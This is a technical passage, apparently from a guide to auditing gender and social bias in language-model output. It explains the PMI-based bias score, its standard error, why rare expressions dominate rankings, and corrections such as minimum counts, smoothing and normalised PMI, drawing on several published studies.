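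The bias score predates its use on language models. Valentini's thesis traces it to Turney, who in 2002 subtracted a phrase's PMI with "poor" from its PMI with "excellent" to sort product reviews into positive and negative. Turney got the counts from a search engine.

Bordia and Bowman were early to apply the score to model-written text. They trained a recurrent network, an older design that processes text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, on each of their three collections. They had each network write about a million words, then scored every word except function words and gendered words. A positive score meant that a word appeared more often within ten words of female terms such as "she" than of male terms, and a negative score meant the reverse.

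They summarized the scores by averaging their absolute values. They also fitted a straight line to predict a word's score in the model's text from its score in the training text. A slope of 1 would mean that the differences in score between words carried over in full.

| Training text | Average size of score in training text | Average size in model's text | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
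| WikiText-2 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| CNN/Daily Mail | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.22 |

By these measures, the models reproduced only part of the bias in their training text. But the slopes probably understate how much bias carried over, because random error in the training scores flattens them. Some words were more biased in the generated text than in the training text. For the model trained on CNN/Daily Mail, the score for "crying" rose from 0.28 to 0.70, and the score for "leadership" moved from −0.25 to −0.74. Bordia and Bowman picked these words because they fit familiar stereotypes and responded well to an attempt to reduce the bias, so they are not a fair sample.

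The study's main purpose was to reduce gender bias. Bordia and Bowman added a training penalty that discouraged the model from encoding gender in its representations of words that aren't gendered. For CNN/Daily Mail, a moderate penalty lowered the average bias score from 0.51 to 0.34, but the strongest one raised it to 0.62.

There is a problem with the formula as they printed it. They define the rate of a word w near words of gender g as

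P(w | g) = [ c(w, g) / Σ c(wᵢ, g) ] / [ c(g) / Σ c(wᵢ) ]

Here c(w, g) is the number of times w appears in a window around words of gender g, and c(g) is the number of those gendered words in the text. The expression before the main division sign is already the rate that the bias score needs. Dividing it by the share of gendered words in the text adds a constant to every score:

printed score = bias score + log [ c(m) / c(f) ]

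The constant is zero if a text has as many female words as male ones. Otherwise, it shifts every score by the same amount. Qian, Muaz and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function*, trained a similar model on Daily Mail articles and found 1.415 male words for every female word in its output. At that ratio, the constant is 0.35, so a word equally common near male and female words would score 0.35 and appear to lean towards women. A word about 29 per cent less common near female words than near male ones would score zero and appear neutral.

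The constant shifts every word's score by the same amount, so it has no effect on the ranking or the slopes, but it affects the average sizes and the sign of any score near zero. The extra division may be a slip in the printed formula, since Bordia and Bowman also say that a score of zero means a perfectly neutral word, which is true only without the constant.

Leaving out the totals causes a similar shift. Qian and colleagues computed one score from raw counts and another after dividing by the number of male or female words. Bordia and Bowman's penalty lowered the average raw-count score from 0.531 to 0.381 but raised the average divided score from 0.282 to 0.329. The penalty had reduced the number of male words per female word from 1.415 to 1.028, so the model mentioned women almost as often as men, but the words around them differed slightly more than before.

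Qian and colleagues point out that mentioning one gender more often can itself be a form of bias. That is a good reason to report how often a model mentions each gender, but as a separate figure, because raw counts mix whom the model writes about with how it describes them.

### Comparison with word embeddings

When Valentini and colleagues published their study, most researchers measured bias in large text collections with word embeddings. An embedding represents each word as a long list of numbers, which a program learns from the contexts where the word appears. Words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. To measure gender bias, researchers check, for example, whether the numbers for "nurse" are closer to those for female words or male words.

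The result is a similarity that has no direct interpretation in the text. The bias score is easier to explain. In English Wikipedia, Valentini and colleagues found a score of 1.32 for "nurse", which means the word was 3.73 times as likely to appear near female words as near male ones.

To test whether this simpler measure performs worse, they compared it with two kinds of embeddings, GloVe and SGNS, on Wikipedia and on a collection of film and television subtitles. They checked the scores against three outside sources: the percentage of women in various US occupations, the percentage of women among people with a given unisex name, and the Glasgow Norms, in which people rated thousands of words from very feminine to very masculine. The table gives the correlations.

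| Text | Compared with | PMI bias score | GloVe | SGNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | occupations | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wikipedia | names | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Wikipedia | ratings | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Subtitles | occupations | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Subtitles | names | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Subtitles | ratings | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

The bias score does about as well as the embeddings, except on occupations in the subtitles, where SGNS is clearly ahead. The embeddings also did better on the ratings when Valentini and colleagues gave less weight to uncertain scores. With that weighting, SGNS reached 0.66 on Wikipedia and the bias score 0.44. This weighted comparison is not quite even, because the uncertainty of an embedding score reflects only the choice of gendered words, while that of the bias score reflects chance in the counts.

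Embeddings also pick up indirect associations, since two words that never appear together can have similar vectors if they share neighbours. This helps when a word is rare, but it can make a result impossible to trace. In the subtitles, "evil" appeared more often near male words, yet an embedding measure associated it with women. With the bias score, an auditor can look up the sentences that were counted.

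Valentini and colleagues measured bias in text written by people and explicitly excluded bias in models. The arithmetic is the same for generated text, but their correlations come from collections of 1.2 and 2.4 billion words. An audit of a few hundred stories has far smaller counts, so its scores will be much less stable.

### More than two groups

The bias score compares two sets of texts, so an auditor with more than two groups has to decide which comparisons to make. Islam had messages for four age groups and compared each group with the other three pooled. This gives one score per group for each expression and requires no separate control group.

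The drawback is that when two groups are portrayed similarly, each lowers the other's scores for the words they share. Suppose "wisdom" occurs 2 times per 10,000 words in messages for people aged 18–24 and 25–44, and 8 times in messages for those aged 45–64 and 65 or over. If each group has the same amount of text, the average for the three younger groups is 4, so the word is twice as common for the oldest group as for the rest, but four times as common as for the youngest group alone.

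*Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) also compares a concept's count for one identity with its counts for the others. It adds a chi-squared test of whether the concept is spread more unevenly across the identities than chance would explain. The test gives a single result for all the identities together, so the auditor still needs a score to see which one stands out.

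If the auditor has a suitable default, it is usually clearer to use it as the control for every group. Subtracting one group's score from another's then gives the bias score between those two groups, because the control rate cancels just as P(w) did. In the earlier example, "inspiring" occurred 30 times per 10,000 words for a blind Ana, 25 times for a deaf Ana and 6 times for an Ana with no description. The scores against the undescribed Ana are 1.61 for the blind Ana and 1.43 for the deaf one. The difference of 0.18 means the word is 1.2 times as common for the blind Ana as for the deaf one.

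## Why rare expressions get extreme scores

In almost any ranking by raw bias score, expressions that the model wrote only a few times fill both the top and the bottom, as when C outranked A in the table of five expressions. There are four reasons. Chance changes small counts by a larger proportion than large ones. A small count also allows only a few possible scores. Plain PMI has a maximum that rare words reach easily. Finally, an auditor who ranks thousands of expressions picks out the ones whose scores chance has made most extreme.

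### Sampling error

An auditor sees only one of the many batches of texts that the model could have written. If the auditor ran the same prompts again, A might occur 112 times instead of 120 in the texts about the group of interest, and C might occur two or six times instead of four. The standard error of a score is the typical distance between the score from one batch and the true value.

If an expression could appear in many places and has a small chance of appearing in each, its count typically varies by about its own square root. A count of 100 varies by about 10, or 10 per cent, and a count of 4 varies by about 2, or 50 per cent. In general, a count of a varies by about 1/√a as a proportion of its size.

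A 10 per cent rise in any count adds about 0.10 to its natural logarithm. The standard error of a count a is about 1/√a as a proportion of the count, so the standard error of its logarithm is also about 1/√a.

The bias score is the difference between two such logarithms, one for the count a in the group of interest and one for the count b in the control group. When two independent errors combine, their squares add up, even if one quantity is subtracted from the other. The squares here are 1/a and 1/b, which gives

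standard error ≈ √(1/a + 1/b)

Valentini and colleagues derive the same formula from the log odds ratio. Their full version has two more terms under the square root, 1 divided by the count of everything else in each group. For A, these terms add about 0.00002 to a sum of 0.025, so omitting them barely changes the result. They matter when we count texts and an expression appears in a large share of them. If it appears in 60 of 100 texts in one group and 30 of 100 in the other, the standard error of the log odds ratio is 0.30 with the extra terms and 0.22 without them.

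| Expression | Group of interest | Control group | Bias score | Standard error | Score divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 60 | 0.69 | 0.16 | 4.4 |
| B | 12 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| C | 4 | 1 | 1.39 | 1.12 | 1.2 |
| D | 15 | 0 | infinite | undefined | none |
| E | 900 | 750 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.7 |

A and B have the same score, but B's standard error is three times as large. C has the highest finite score but the weakest evidence, because its score is barely larger than its standard error. E ranks last, but the evidence that it differs between the groups is much stronger than for C. D has no finite score because the formula would require dividing by zero.

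The standard error depends mostly on the smaller of the two counts. For C, the single control occurrence contributes 1 to a sum of 1.25. If C had occurred 400 times in the group of interest and still only once in the control group, the standard error would be about 1.0. C would clearly be more common in the group of interest, but nobody could tell whether it was 150 or 1,000 times as common.

More text reduces the error slowly. If C kept appearing at the same rates, the auditor would need 50 times as much text to measure C as precisely as A.

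The formula also assumes that occurrences are independent, but occurrences of a word within the same story are not. Counting every occurrence gives "piano" in the earlier example a score of 1.10 with a standard error of 0.52. Counting the stories that contain it (3 against 5) gives a score of −0.51 with a standard error of 0.73, which better reflects how little the auditor knows.

Very small counts cause a further problem, because standard errors are usually interpreted using the normal distribution, or bell curve, which fits small counts badly. Ted Dunning warned about this in a 1993 paper, *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, and pointed out that rare events make up a large part of real text. For C, the bell curve makes a coincidence look more surprising than it is. If the model uses C equally often for both groups, the bell curve puts the chance of a score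 at least this far from zero at about 21 per cent. The exact figure, found by counting the possible ways to divide five occurrences, is 37.5 per cent.

### Few possible scores

Counts are whole numbers, so a rare expression can get only a few different scores. Suppose that an expression occurs four times in total and that the two groups have equal amounts of text. These are all the possible results:

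| Group of interest | Control group | Ratio of rates | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | none | infinite |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1/3 | −1.10 |
| 0 | 4 | 0 | minus infinity |

An expression that occurs four times cannot have a score between 0 and 1.10. If the model uses it 1.5 times as often for the group of interest, its true score is 0.41, so the measured ratio will show no difference, show a difference in the wrong direction, or be at least twice as large as it should be. An expression that occurs only once has a score of either plus or minus infinity.

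Rare expressions have so few possible scores that hundreds of them can share the same one. A program that sorts expressions by score may then list the tied ones alphabetically or in the order they first appeared, and a reader may mistake this order for a ranking.

A single occurrence can also change a rare expression's score substantially. The next table shows how the scores change if the control texts contain one fewer or one more occurrence.

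| Expression | One fewer in control | Actual score | One more in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| B | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| C | infinite | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| D | not possible | infinite | 2.71 |
| E | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

One more story could therefore move C from the highest finite score to a tie with A, while E's score would need dozens more occurrences to change noticeably.

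Whole-number counts push up the PMI scores of rare word pairs. Church and Hanks give the example of two words that each occur about 10 times per million words. Their formula predicts that, if the words are unrelated, they will occur together 0.0015 times in a collection of 15 million words. The actual count has to be a whole number, so most such pairs never occur together, and a program that lists only the pairs it has found will leave them out. A pair that occurs together once, perhaps by accident, has done so 667 times as often as expected and scores 9.4 in base 2. Church and Hanks's rough rule was that pairs scoring above 3 tend to be interesting.

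Church and Hanks (1990) described their score as "unstable when the counts are very small" and ignored pairs that occurred together five times or fewer, a threshold they called "simple but arbitrary". They also noted that they could rarely show that two words avoid each other, because the expected count is already close to zero and the observed count would have to be even lower.

### Ceilings

The maximum PMI between two words is higher when both words are rare. Two words can't occur together more often than the rarer one occurs, so PMI is highest when the rarer word never appears without the other. It then equals −log P(w), where P(w) is the probability of the more common word. For two equally common words that always appear together, this is 6.9 if each makes up one word in a thousand and 13.8 if each makes up one in a million.

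An example from Church and Hanks shows what this does to a ranking. A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, had extracted about 4.1 million combinations of subject, verb and object from news articles. They listed the objects of the verb "drink" by their PMI with it. These are five of the 19, with scores in base 2:

| Object | Times with "drink" | PMI |
|---|---|---|
| martinis | 3 | 12.6 |
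| champagne | 3 | 10.9 |
| beer | 29 | 9.9 |
| coffee | 12 | 9.7 |
| water | 43 | 7.2 |

"Drink" was the verb in 660 of the combinations, so no object could score higher than the base-2 logarithm of 4,112,943 / 660, which is 12.6. "Martinis" reached this maximum with only three occurrences, all of which must have been as the object of "drink". "Water" was the object of "drink" 43 times but scored lower, because people also carry water, pump it and pollute it. Judging by its score, it was an object about 1,800 times in all.

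The list is reasonable, since people do drink martinis. But PMI measures how exclusively a word occurs with "drink", and a word that has occurred only three times can easily look exclusive. Eleven of the 19 objects on the list occurred with "drink" five times or fewer, so the threshold that Church and Hanks used elsewhere would have removed them.

In PMI with a group, the group takes the place of the common word, so the maximum is the same for every expression. It is −log P(G), where P(G) is the group's share of the text. If that share is half, the maximum is 0.69. A word that occurs only once, in a story about the group, always reaches this maximum. A spelling mistake that the model made only once, in a story about a disabled character, would therefore score 0.69, above the 0.41 for "inspiring".

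The bias score has no such maximum, but that doesn't help the ranking: the spelling mistake still comes first, now with an infinite score.

Among expressions found in both groups, rare ones lead a ranking by bias score because they can easily reach their maximum score by chance, even though that maximum is lower than for common expressions. If the groups have equal amounts of text, an expression with n occurrences in total can be at most n − 1 times as common in one group as in the other. Its highest finite score is therefore log(n − 1), which is 1.39 for 5 occurrences and 4.60 for 100. C, with 4 occurrences in one group and 1 in the other, has the highest finite score possible for five occurrences.

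### Ranking picks the luckiest

When an auditor scores thousands of expressions and then looks at the most extreme ones, some will be extreme only by luck. A large difference found this way is therefore weaker evidence than one found for a single expression chosen in advance.

A rare expression can look tied to one group by chance. If the two groups have equal amounts of text and the model uses an expression equally often for both, each occurrence is equally likely to fall in either group, so four occurrences are like four coin tosses. Of the 16 possible sequences, 6 have two heads and two tails. The other 10 split 3 to 1 or 4 to 0, so the expression will look at least three times as common in one group 62.5 per cent of the time.

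| Total occurrences | Smallest split that gives a threefold ratio | Chance of at least a threefold ratio, in either direction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 to 1 | 62.5% |
| 8 | 6 to 2 | 29% |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 4% |
| 40 | 30 to 10 | 0.2% |
| 100 | 75 to 25 | less than one in a million |

A threefold ratio gives a bias score of 1.10 whether an expression occurs 4 times or 100 times, although chance could easily produce that ratio with 4 occurrences and would almost never produce it with 100.

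Most distinct expressions in any collection of text are rare, which makes the problem much worse. In *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics Based on Word Embeddings*, Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2022) analysed the English Wikipedia of April 2021, about 1.7 billion words of text. They kept the 222,144 different words that occurred at least 100 times. More than half of these occurred no more than 316 times, and only 117 occurred more than a million times. Over most of the range, the number of different words roughly doubled each time frequency fell by a factor of about three. Word sequences are usually rarer than the words they contain, so an auditor who counts sequences will find even more rare expressions.

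Suppose an audit covers 10,000 expressions, and the model is equally likely to use each one for either group. Of these expressions, 8,000 occur 4 times, 1,900 occur 20 times and 100 occur 100 times. About 2,500 of those that occur 4 times will look at least three times as common for the group of interest. So will about 39 of those that occur 20 times, and almost certainly none of those that occur 100 times. About 500 expressions will have infinite scores, and nearly all of them will be ones that occur 4 times.

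If we add one expression with a real difference, which occurs 75 times for the group of interest and 25 times for the control group, it scores 1.10. It ranks below more than 500 expressions that differ only by chance and ties with about 2,000 others, so an auditor who reads only the top 100 will not see it.

Selecting expressions by score also exaggerates real differences. Suppose that the model uses an expression 1.5 times as often for the group of interest, that the expression occurs five times, and that the auditor reads only expressions with scores above 1. A split of 3 to 2, which matches the true ratio, scores only 0.41, so the auditor doesn't see the expression. The score exceeds 1 only if the split is 4 to 1 or 5 to 0, which happens about a third of the time. So whenever the auditor does see the expression, it looks at least four times as common for the group. Statisticians call this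 the winner's curse. New texts would probably show a much smaller difference.

### Right on average but unreliable for ranking

In the Wikipedia study, Valentini and colleagues mainly tested whether a word's frequency affects its measured gender bias. They scored each word by how much more often it appeared within ten words of female terms than of male terms, and also scored it with GloVe and SGNS embeddings. They then grouped the words into frequency bands (100 to about 316 occurrences, about 316 to 1,000, and so on) and computed the average and spread of the scores in each band.

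Both embedding measures depended on word frequency. Very common words leaned towards men on average, and with GloVe, rare words leaned towards women. The average PMI-based score showed no such trend and leaned only slightly towards men in every frequency band. But the spread of the PMI-based scores tended to grow as words became rarer, which Valentini and colleagues attribute to the known noisiness of PMI at low frequencies.

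These results could still reflect real differences, since common words might appear more often in texts about men. To rule this out, Valentini and colleagues made five copies of Wikipedia with all the words in random order. Shuffling removed each word's context but didn't change its frequency, so any remaining pattern had to come from frequency alone. They scored every word in each copy and averaged its five scores.

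The embedding measures still associated common words with men, and the effect was large for words that occurred more than about 10,000 times. The average PMI-based score stayed roughly constant across all frequencies, again with a slight lean towards men.

Valentini and colleagues suggest that the slight lean comes from the imbalance between the gendered terms. In their Wikipedia text, the eight male terms occurred about 24.8 million times and the eight female terms about 8.4 million times. Taking logarithms could turn this imbalance into a lean. If a word is expected to occur 10 times near female terms, five occurrences too few lower the logarithm by 0.69, while five too many raise it by only 0.41, so random error lowers the average logarithm a little. The average falls less for the male terms, because their counts are larger and vary less in proportion. This effect should fade as words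 become more common, so it probably doesn't explain the lean at every frequency.

The study rightly counts the flat average as an advantage of PMI over embeddings. An auditor who wants to know whether rare words as a group lean towards women can trust the PMI-based average more than the GloVe one. But the flat average is little evidence that any particular rare word's score is reliable. Averaging the five shuffled copies also removed more than half of the random error that a single copy would have shown.

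Errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average, but a ranking moves them to opposite ends of the list. If a thousand people who all weigh 70 kilos are weighed on a bathroom scale that can be off by 10 kilos either way, the average reading will be very close to 70. A list of the ten heaviest people will be useless, because it will contain the ten whose readings were too high by the most.

The same applies to words with different amounts of random error. For example, an auditor might score two sets of words that the model uses equally often for both groups. Each word in one set is expected to occur 10 times in each group's texts, and each word in the other 1,000 times. The average score is close to zero in both sets, but the standard error is about 0.45 for the rare words and 0.045 for the common ones. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest-scoring 1 per cent of rare words will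 look at least 2.8 times as common for the group of interest as for the other group, compared with only about 1.1 times for the common words. If the auditor merges the two sets into one ranking, rare words will take almost every place at the top and bottom.

This problem is likely to be worse in an audit of generated stories than in the Wikipedia study. Every word in that study occurred at least 100 times overall, though fewer times near gendered terms. In a few hundred short stories, a content word that occurs 100 times would be common.

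### Differences that rare expressions hide

Sampling error can also hide a real difference. *On the Interpretability and Significance of Bias Metrics in Texts* compares "nurture" with its rarer synonym "nourish" in Wikipedia. The score for "nurture" was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce it, but the score for "nourish" was not. A researcher who looked up only "nourish" could not tell whether Wikipedia used the word evenly for both genders or had too few examples to show a difference.

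A and B in the table show how frequency alone can produce such a result. Both are twice as common for the group of interest. A's score is 4.4 times its standard error, which chance would very rarely produce. B's is only 1.4 times, and a difference of that size turns up fairly often even when the groups don't differ. If A and B were synonyms, an auditor who checked only B might report that the model treats the two groups alike.

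## More text, minimum counts, smoothing and normalising

A and B in the table of five expressions have the same bias score and differ only in how much text supports it. The most direct remedy is to generate more text until B's counts are similar to A's. If that would cost too much, auditors drop rare expressions, add a small amount to every count, or divide each score by a number that depends on the expression's frequency.

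### More text

An auditor can estimate in advance how much text they will need to detect a difference. Suppose the model uses an expression twice as often for the group of interest, giving it a true score of 0.69. The auditor wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference (the power of the test) and accepts a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference.

If measured scores follow a normal distribution, a 5 per cent false-alarm rate means that a score counts as a detection only if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. About 80 per cent of measured scores fall above a point 0.84 standard errors below the true score. To be detected 80 per cent of the time, a true score must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors from zero. For a true score of 0.69, the standard error can be at most 0.69 / 2.80, or about 0.247.

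The formula that Valentini and colleagues derive for the standard error, √(1/a + 1/b), turns this limit into counts. If the groups have equal amounts of text, a doubled rate means that a = 2b, which gives

1/(2b) + 1/b = 1.5/b = 0.247², so b ≈ 24.5

The auditor needs about 25 occurrences of the expression in the control texts and 49 in the texts about the group of interest. If the expression appears once per 10,000 words in the control texts, each set must contain about 245,000 words, or 490 stories of 500 words. The amount of text needed rises quickly as the difference between the two rates shrinks.

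| True ratio of rates | Control occurrences | Occurrences in the group of interest | 500-word stories per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 26 | about 170 |
| 2 | 25 | 49 | about 490 |
| 1.5 | 80 | 119 | about 1,600 |
| 1.2 | 433 | 519 | about 8,700 |

B occurs 12 and 6 times, about a quarter of the number needed, so an auditor would detect a real doubling only about 28 per cent of the time.

These figures are minimums. They apply to one expression chosen in advance, and searching through thousands of expressions requires a stricter test and therefore more text. They also assume that occurrences are independent. A word like "piano" repeats within a story, so the auditor should treat the figures for such words as the number of stories that contain the word.

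More text makes the scores of the expressions an auditor already cares about more reliable, but it does not remove rare expressions from the top of a raw ranking. If the collection doubles, an expression that occurred four times will occur about eight times, but new expressions will also appear, each only once or twice. Even in 1.7 billion words of Wikipedia, rare words far outnumbered common ones.

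### Minimum counts

Researchers usually deal with rare expressions by ignoring any that fall below a minimum count. These minimums vary widely, partly because researchers apply them to different things.

| Study | What the minimum applies to | Minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Proebsting and Poliak | a word and a group term together | 3 |
| Rudinger and colleagues | a word and a group term together | 5 |
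| Church and Hanks | two words together | 6 |
| Valentini and colleagues | a word anywhere in Wikipedia | 100 |

The Wikipedia minimum is less strict than it looks beside the others, because most occurrences of a word are nowhere near a gendered term. If a word that occurs 100 times were scattered at random through that collection, about 10 occurrences would fall within ten words of a female term and about 29 within ten words of a male one. Its score would have a standard error of about 0.37, more than twice that of A. This helps explain why the scores of rare words still varied so widely in the Wikipedia study after the minimum had removed the rarest.

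Church and Hanks regarded their threshold as a stopgap. They would have preferred to discard pairs that failed a significance test, but that required estimating the variance of the counts, which they left for later work.

### A minimum of three in model-written captions

The study by Proebsting and Poliak shows what a low minimum count keeps and what it removes. They gave language models the task that crowdworkers had done for the Stanford corpus, writing a true, a possible and a false new caption for each original one. Each model did this for a third of the original training captions. They checked 300 of each model's caption pairs by hand and agreed with the intended label for 94 per cent of GPT-4's pairs, 90 per cent of Llama 2's and 84 per cent of Mistral's, compared with 93 per cent of the crowdworkers'. They dropped a fourth model, PaLM 2, because they agreed with only 77 per cent of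 its labels.

Before looking at social groups, they tested how formulaic the captions were. They trained a classifier to guess whether a new caption was true, possible or false without seeing the original. It was right for 72 per cent of the crowdworkers' captions and for 86 to 96 per cent of the models'. The models' captions were also highly repetitive. "Swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's training captions, usually in false ones.

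They then ranked the words that occurred with each group term at least three times. The lists for men included words about work, fighting and sport, such as "boxing" and "football", and the lists for women included words about the home, leisure and appearance, such as "oven", "groceries" and "makeup". They also reported whether each word passed a significance test. GPT-4's top word for "man" was "spiderman" and its top word for "woman" was "ballgown". Neither passed, although "shaving" and "mowing" passed further down the list for "man". In the crowdworkers' captions, none of the ten top words for "man" passed, and they included "nose", "container" and "popcorn", so a minimum count of three still left a good deal of noise in the rankings.

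For race and nationality terms, the same minimum removed almost every word. Proebsting and Poliak listed up to five words for each term that appeared in an original caption. The only word listed was "is" for "caucasian" in GPT-4's definitely true captions and for "chinese" in the crowdworkers', presumably because no other word had reached three co-occurrences. GPT-4's slightly longer lists could include "swimming", which is uninformative about the group because GPT-4 wrote it about everyone. Only "asian", a more common term, had full lists of content words, including "sushi" and "food".

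They call the racial associations unclear and suggest that this may be because the models mention race much less often than the crowdworkers did. Their results are therefore weak evidence about racial stereotypes in the models. Lowering the minimum count would not have helped, because it would only have added words with one or two co-occurrences. The results for age mostly reflected the task, with "elderly" associated with "senior" in true captions and with "young" in false ones. The study also used a single prompt, so some of the patterns may depend on its wording.

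### Where to set the minimum

An auditor has to decide which count must reach the minimum. Requiring at least five occurrences in each group would remove C from the table, but it would also remove D, which occurs 15 times in one group and never in the other. D is the table's clearest example of an expression reserved for one group. Requiring five occurrences only in the group of interest would keep D but treat the groups unequally, because it would remove an expression that occurred 15 times in the control texts and never in the group of interest.

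It is better to apply the minimum to the combined count from both groups. A minimum of ten removes C, keeps D, and treats expressions tied to either group the same way. It doesn't change the remaining expressions' scores, so each score still gives the ratio of two rates.

A minimum count creates an abrupt cutoff. With a minimum of 20, B is dropped because it occurs only 18 times, while an expression that occurs 20 times counts in full, although the evidence for the two is nearly the same. Some of the dropped expressions may be important. If a model uses a slur twice in 10,000 stories, both times about the same group, any reasonable minimum will exclude it, but the auditor would certainly want to know about it. Expressions below the minimum should therefore go into a separate list for someone to skim. Merging variants before applying the minimum will bring some of them above it.

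### Smoothing

Smoothing replaces the edge with a gradual reduction. The auditor adds the same amount, k, to every count before computing the score:

smoothed score(w) = log [ (a + k) / (b + k) ]

This version assumes that the groups have equal amounts of text. Adding k has the same effect as k extra occurrences of each expression in each group. With k = 5, the extra occurrences hardly matter for a count of 900, but they outweigh the real evidence for a count of 1. The next table shows the five expressions and a spelling mistake that occurs once in the group of interest and never in the control texts.

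| Expression | Counts | Raw score | 0.01 added | 0.5 added | 5 added | 50 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 and 60 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| B | 12 and 6 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.10 |
| C | 4 and 1 | 1.39 | 1.38 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| D | 15 and 0 | infinite | 7.31 | 3.43 | 1.39 | 0.26 |
| E | 900 and 750 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| spelling mistake | 1 and 0 | infinite | 4.62 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 0.02 |

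Adding any positive amount to the counts makes the infinite scores finite. Valentini and colleagues added 0.01 solely for that purpose, which is harmless when every word occurs at least 100 times. In an audit of a few hundred stories, adding 0.01 would rank the spelling mistake second, far above every expression found in both groups. Adding 0.5 still leaves the mistake level with C and above A. Adding 5 gives the ranking D, A, B, C, with E and the mistake tied at the bottom, which is close to what most readers would choose from the counts. Adding 50 puts even D below A, and puts B, a possible doubling, below E.

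C drops below A once k exceeds about 2.1. The appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* describes values of k from 0.1 to 3 as common, so two auditors could both follow ordinary practice and rank these two expressions in opposite orders.

The amount added to each rate can change which word ranks first. *Simple maths for keywords* (Kilgarriff, 2009) illustrates this with three invented words in two collections. "Obscurish" occurred 10 times per million words in the first collection and never in the second, "middling" 200 and 100 times, and "common" 12,000 and 10,000 times. "Obscurish" ranked first when 1 was added to each rate per million, "middling" when 100 was added, and "common" when 1,000 was added.

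Results were similar for real text. When Kilgarriff compared student essays in the arts and humanities with essays in the social sciences, adding a small amount gave high ranks to "poem", "historian" and "verb", while adding a large amount favoured "language", "history" and pronouns such as "he" and "she". Only "god" was among the top 15 words in both lists. Both lists are informative, the first about topics and the second partly about grammar, and Kilgarriff concluded that users should choose the amount according to the words that interest them.

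That freedom is a weakness in an audit, because someone who expects a stereotype can try several amounts and keep the one that ranks it first. *Measuring Keyness*, a comparison of methods for finding distinctive words, places Kilgarriff's score among heuristics that "lack any statistical foundation". An auditor can limit the problem by fixing the amount before seeing the scores, or by publishing the rankings for two quite different amounts.

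When the groups have equal amounts of text, the auditor can choose k, the amount added to each count, by deciding how many occurrences in the group of interest, against none in the control texts, should count as a doubling. This works because a smoothed ratio reaches 2 only if a is at least 2b + k. With k = 5, an expression that never occurs in the control texts must occur at least five times in the group of interest to look twice as common, and one that occurs ten times in the control texts must occur at least 25 times. If the model uses an expression equally often for both groups, six occurrences will all fall in one group about 3 per cent of the time, and five will do so about 6 per cent of the time, so 5 or 6 is a sensible starting value for k. In a search through thousands of expressions, many such splits will still occur by chance.

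Software defaults may not suit an audit. Sketch Engine, a program for analysing large collections of text, uses Kilgarriff's formula. In 2009 it added 100 per million words by default, and its documentation now gives 1 per million. For a group with 100,000 words of text, that means adding 10 occurrences or 0.1. With 0.1 added, D scores 5.02 and the ranking is almost as noisy as the raw one.

When the groups have different amounts of text, adding the same number to both counts creates a false difference. Suppose an expression occurs 4 times in 100,000 words about the group of interest and 8 times in 200,000 control words, so the rates are equal. Adding 5 to each count makes it look 1.4 times as common for the group of interest. Adding the same number to both rates, as Kilgarriff does, avoids this, and so does adding to the counts in proportion to the amount of text, which here means adding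 5 and 10.

Smoothing also reduces real differences. B's score with 5 added corresponds to a ratio of 1.55, although its rate in the sample is twice the control rate. A reader who takes the smoothed score as the ratio of the rates will underestimate the difference, so the auditor should print the raw counts beside it. Using the same k for every expression is also crude, since five imaginary occurrences are plausible for "day" but probably too many for "ballgown". A prior drawn from a reference text fixes this by adding more to words that are common in general.

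### Normalising

Normalising changes the score itself. As two words that always occur together become rarer, their PMI keeps rising, up to −log P(x, y). In 2009 Gerlof Bouma proposed dividing PMI by this maximum:

nPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) / −log P(x, y)

Normalised PMI (nPMI) is 1 for two words that occur only together, 0 for two that are independent and, in the limit, −1 for two that never occur together. *Two Roads Diverged* (2016) studies how Twitter users write about *guanxi*, the Chinese practice of building personal connections. It uses nPMI to weight the links in a network of words because the score has an upper limit and rare words have less influence on it.

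Another correction squares the joint probability inside the logarithm:

PMI²(x, y) = log [ P(x, y)² / ( P(x) × P(y) ) ] = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

The added term is always negative, and more negative for rarer pairs. In the news articles that Church and Hanks used, "martinis" scored 12.6 (in base 2) as an object of "drink" with 3 occurrences, while "beer" scored 9.9 with 29. Squaring the joint probability changes the scores to about −7.8 for "martinis" and −7.2 for "beer", which ranks "beer" higher.

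A third correction changes the probability of one of the words. Levy, Goldberg and Dagan, in *Improving Distributional Similarity with Lessons Learned from Word Embeddings*, took it from word2vec, a program that learns embeddings. They raise each context word's count to the power of 0.75 before turning the counts into probabilities:

P₀.₇₅(c) = count(c)^0.75 / Σ count(c′)^0.75

This makes rare words look more common than they are. If a text contains only two different words and the rarer one makes up 1 per cent of it, that word's probability rises to about 3 per cent. Since that probability is in the denominator of PMI, every PMI involving the rare word falls by about 1.1. Levy and colleagues call the preference for rare words PMI's "Achilles' heel". Their correction improved results on tests of word similarity and analogy by an average of more than three points per task.

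### Corrections that cancel

These corrections were designed for pairs of words. A bias score is the difference between two PMIs for the same expression, so much of the corrections' effect cancels out.

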